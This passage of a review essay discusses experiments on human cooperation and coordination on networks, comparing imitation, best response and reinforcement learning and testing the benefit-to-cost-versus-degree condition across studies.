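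This explanation takes the rule as given, but the fitted numbers come from one game on one lattice and might change with different payoffs or neighbours. Grujić and colleagues' players responded quite differently to their neighbours' choices when positions were shuffled, probably because there is no point in rewarding people they will not meet again. However, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed 400 players in the same design as Traulsen and colleagues' and found that players updated consistently whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. The evidence on whether a fixed network changes people's rule is therefore mixed.

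### Fixed networks where cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that the games in earlier experiments had too low a ratio of benefit to cost for network structure to support cooperation. Under death-birth updating, this ratio must exceed the degree. In Traulsen and colleagues' game the ratio was 3 and the degree 4. In Grujić and colleagues' game the equivalent ratio was about 5.7 and the degree 8.

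Their first experiment easily met the condition, since the benefit was six times the cost and each player had only two neighbours. In it, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, each arranged in a ring. Cooperation stayed high when players kept the same neighbours but declined when positions were reshuffled.

In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues combined ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with degrees of 2, 4 and 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation levelled off on average across the three combinations where the ratio exceeded the degree, and kept falling in the other six. This difference remained after they controlled for the ratio, so large benefits alone did not explain it. Cooperation also fell in the three favourable combinations when they shuffled players' positions.

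Clusters also appeared where the theory predicts them, when the ratio exceeded the degree. Cooperators then had clearly more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. People also experimented less. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent in the unfavourable combinations. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may have experimented so often in Traulsen and colleagues' study because cooperation had poor prospects in that game.

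Three experiments met the condition but found little lasting cooperation. In one, by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, the equivalent ratio was about 5.7, and participants had four neighbours on the lattice and an average of 3.13 on the other network. Rand and colleagues object that this study had only one group per network and that its high-school participants may experiment more. In another, by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), the ratio was 5 and participants in some groups had four neighbours. Participants had to discover the payoffs by playing, which encourages experimentation.

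Grujić and Lenaerts ran the third experiment as part of a test of imitation, with an equivalent ratio of 5 and four neighbours. They expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation, but it fell from about 50 to 30 per cent within ten rounds. They conclude that the condition may need revision. But their groups had only 16 players, and the condition is stricter in small groups. The ratio must exceed 7 in their experiment, by the formula given earlier for regular graphs of limited size.

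| Experiment | Players per group | Degree | Ratio required | Ratio used | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 7 | 3 | fell |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 8.7 | 5.7 | fell |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 7 | 5 | fell |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | large | 4 | about 4 | 5.7 | low |
| Rand and colleagues, students | about 8 | 2 | about 3 | 6 | stable |
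| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | about 2.2 | 4 or 6 | stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | about 5.5 | 6 | stable |

With this correction, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice is the only clear exception in the table. The last row is borderline. Rand and colleagues calculate that with four neighbours, a switching rate of 5.1 per cent raises the required ratio from 4 to 4.99, and group size raises it further.

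The condition could succeed even if people do not imitate. Rand and colleagues point out that when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour receives more than it pays out. The condition would therefore also predict cooperation among people who keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. It is also easier to meet when benefits are large and neighbours are few, and reciprocity between people who meet repeatedly should work well in those settings.

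### Showing and hiding neighbours' payoffs

A more direct way to test for imitation is to hide the neighbours' incomes, which imitators need and best-responders do not.

Grujić and Lenaerts had 144 participants play 50 rounds on four-by-four lattices. All participants saw their neighbours' choices, but only those in five of the nine groups also saw their neighbours' earnings. The distributions of individual cooperation and total earnings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

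The two conditions differed in which players switched actions. A player who earned the same as their neighbours had about a 30 per cent chance of switching in either condition. In the fitted model, a gap of 10 points raised this to about 36 per cent when earnings were hidden and 44 per cent when they were visible. Hidden earnings can predict switching because they are related to the neighbours' choices, which players saw in both conditions. Imitation would produce the extra response to visible earnings, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that it might instead be an emotional reaction to inequality.

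In another of their models, seeing neighbours' earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28 per cent. This is consistent with imitation, because the best-paid neighbours were usually defectors. However, the models treated all 7,200 choices as independent observations, even though the choices came from nine groups of people who reacted to each other, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

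Kirchkamp and Nagel earlier found no difference between showing players each neighbour's payoff and showing them the average payoffs of neighbouring cooperators and defectors. Grujić and Lenaerts explain that players could compare payoffs in both conditions, so both allowed imitation based on payoffs.

These experiments show whether people respond to payoffs, but not whether seeing others' payoffs makes the network affect their behaviour. Testing that requires varying both the information and the network, for example by showing or hiding earnings in fixed and shuffled groups. Zhou and colleagues' theory separates rules that use others' payoffs from rules that use only a player's own, and they also call for experiments that vary what players can see.

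### Learning rules with no network effect

In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez looked for update rules that could reproduce the experimental finding that the network did not matter. They simulated seven rules on random networks, lattices, scale-free networks and two real communication networks and, for comparison, in a population whose links changed every round. Each rule adjusted the players' probabilities of cooperating.

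| Rule | Uses others' payoffs | Cooperation when S = −1/2 and T = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation and pairwise comparison with little noise | yes | mostly dies out, but some survives around hubs |
| Imitate-the-best and a version of death-birth | yes | survives on fixed networks, at a level that depends on the network |
| Copying a random neighbour | no | about 50% on average on every network |
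| Best response | no | dies out on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | no | 30 to 40% on every network |

Under reinforcement learning, players are more likely to repeat an action if its payoff was higher than they had hoped for, and less likely if it fell short. The figures in the table are for players who hope for a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Only this rule matched both the lack of a network effect and the approximate level of cooperation in the experiments.

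Cimini and Sánchez's results don't fully support their conclusion that modellers should stop using payoff comparison to represent people. When they made pairwise comparison very noisy, it also depended little on the network, as Traulsen and colleagues' account would suggest. Cimini and Sánchez add in a note that people could still be using imitate-the-best if they depart from it about 30 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues' later results also weaken the premise that fixed networks never help cooperation.

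The result for best response need not carry over to coordination games, where the better reply depends on the neighbours.

### Coordination on rings and in small groups

The earliest coordination experiments found network effects. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) summarises several of them. In 1998, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus compared rings, where each player had one neighbour on either side, with groups in which everyone played everyone. The rings mostly reached the safe, risk-dominant equilibrium (all-B), while the well-mixed groups more often reached the payoff-dominant one (all-A).

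Antonioni and colleagues regard both results as consistent with theory. The ring result matches Ellison's model, but in the long-run model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, the well-mixed groups should also end up at all-B. The well-mixed groups' starting point explains their result better, since people in these experiments tend to begin with A. In a well-mixed group, A remains the better reply as long as enough of the others play it. On this ring, a single B-player is enough to make B the better reply for both neighbours.

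In a 1999 study by My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer, groups of eight also usually started with A. Well-mixed groups generally ended at the equilibrium that their starting choices favoured. Rings reached all-B more often than well-mixed groups did, especially when A was riskier, but many still reached all-A. Best response described average choices well in the well-mixed groups, but a form of imitation fitted the rings better. This suggests that the network may change the rule players follow as well as the outcome, which a comparison of networks that assumes one fixed rule would miss.

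Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2002) found that rings of 8 or 16 players coordinated on A less often than fully connected groups of three. Grids of 16 coordinated on A less often than rings in which each player had the same number of neighbours.

### More complex networks

Later experiments on more complex networks found much smaller effects. Cassar (2007) placed 18 people on rings, random networks and small-world networks with an average of four neighbours each. In most of the ten runs, many people played A at the start and everyone played A by the end. Small-world networks appeared to do best, but Antonioni and colleagues consider the differences small and their statistical significance doubtful. They also describe an experiment with six players per network in which most groups coordinated on A regardless of the network.

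Antonioni and colleagues chose a game and networks that would make an effect as likely as possible. In normalised form their game has S = −1 and T = 1/2, so A is the better reply only if more than two thirds of a player's neighbours choose it. They compared random networks with networks made of four cliques, each with five people all linked to each other. Everyone had five neighbours, so each clique member had four inside the clique and one outside.

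A best-responder in this game chooses A only if at least four neighbours do, so each clique can keep its own convention, like the groups of five described earlier. In simulations of best response from the starting shares seen in the laboratory, random networks usually ended with everyone choosing A, while most clique networks ended with some cliques on A and others on B.

Eighty people took part, in four sessions of 20. In each session, they played 30 rounds on each of four networks, two of each type. Players saw how many neighbours had chosen each strategy but not what those neighbours had earned, so they could not imitate the more successful ones.

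About 85 per cent of players started with A, and most groups moved quickly towards full coordination on it. The share of A did not differ significantly between the two types of network, whereas the simulations had predicted a difference of about 31 per cent. In the final round, all five members played A in 75 per cent of the cliques, and four of the five did in another 12.5 per cent. Two of the eight clique networks ended with A and B established in different cliques. Such splits were less common on the random networks, so the cliques did have some local effect.

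How players chose explains why cliques mattered less than predicted. Under strict best response, two B-players in a clique are enough to make the other three members prefer B. When 85 per cent of players start with A, about one clique in six has at least two B-players. But people's chance of choosing A rose gradually with the number of A-neighbours, rather than jumping at the threshold, and also depended on their own last choice. When Antonioni and colleagues put this observed rule into their simulations, the difference between the networks disappeared.

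They conclude that people do not use best response. Their evidence rules out strict best response, but a noisy form of it remains possible, because logit response also produces a gradual curve. Cassar found that both best response and a tendency to repeat one's last choice helped explain behaviour in an equivalent game.

The finding of no network effect also has limits, because the experiment had only four separate sessions and the same people played on both types of network. Nearly everyone started on the side of the threshold that favours A. Theories of equilibrium selection differ most clearly when a population starts evenly split or when rare mistakes have a very long time to accumulate, and neither was true of these groups.

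### When everyone can see everyone's payoffs

Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, gave players much more information. They ran 32 sessions with 25 people each, on random networks and on networks with a well-connected core of five and a periphery of 20. After each of the 40 rounds, players saw everyone's choices and payoffs. Positions then changed, so nobody could build a relationship with a neighbour.

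Players chose an effort level between 0 and 40 instead of one of two strategies. A neighbour's effort made a player's own effort more worthwhile in half the sessions and less worthwhile in the other half. Each game had only one equilibrium, so the experiment tested which rule people follow, not which equilibrium they select. Players who best-respond would reach that equilibrium within a few rounds, even if they made some mistakes.

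The participants did not reach the equilibrium. Players in more central positions, whose equilibrium efforts differ most from what they would choose alone, adjusted their efforts toward it, but not far enough. Across the four treatments, average effort rose by only 0.65 to 0.88 for each one-unit increase in equilibrium effort.

In the core-periphery network with reinforcing efforts, imitation could explain why core players chose less than the equilibrium effort. In equilibrium, core players choose 25 and peripheral players 12.5, but core players averaged about 21 in the last ten rounds. Choi and colleagues calculate that if players copy the highest earner in the same kind of position, the core should settle at 21.2 and the periphery at 12.1.

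At an effort of 21.2, a core player would still gain about 2.1 points from one more unit of effort. But every other core player is a neighbour and would gain the same amount, so the player who raised its effort would earn no more than the others, and nobody would have a reason to copy it. The same kind of cancellation removes the advantage of clusters when imitators compare themselves with someone they also play against.

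Choi and colleagues extended this to a rule in which players give more weight to high earners and to people in similar positions. With one set of parameters for all four treatments, the rule reproduced the weak response to position and the direction in which efforts departed from equilibrium. They estimated those parameters from the same data, so the close fit is not an independent test. The 21.2 figure for the core, however, follows from the payoffs and the network alone.
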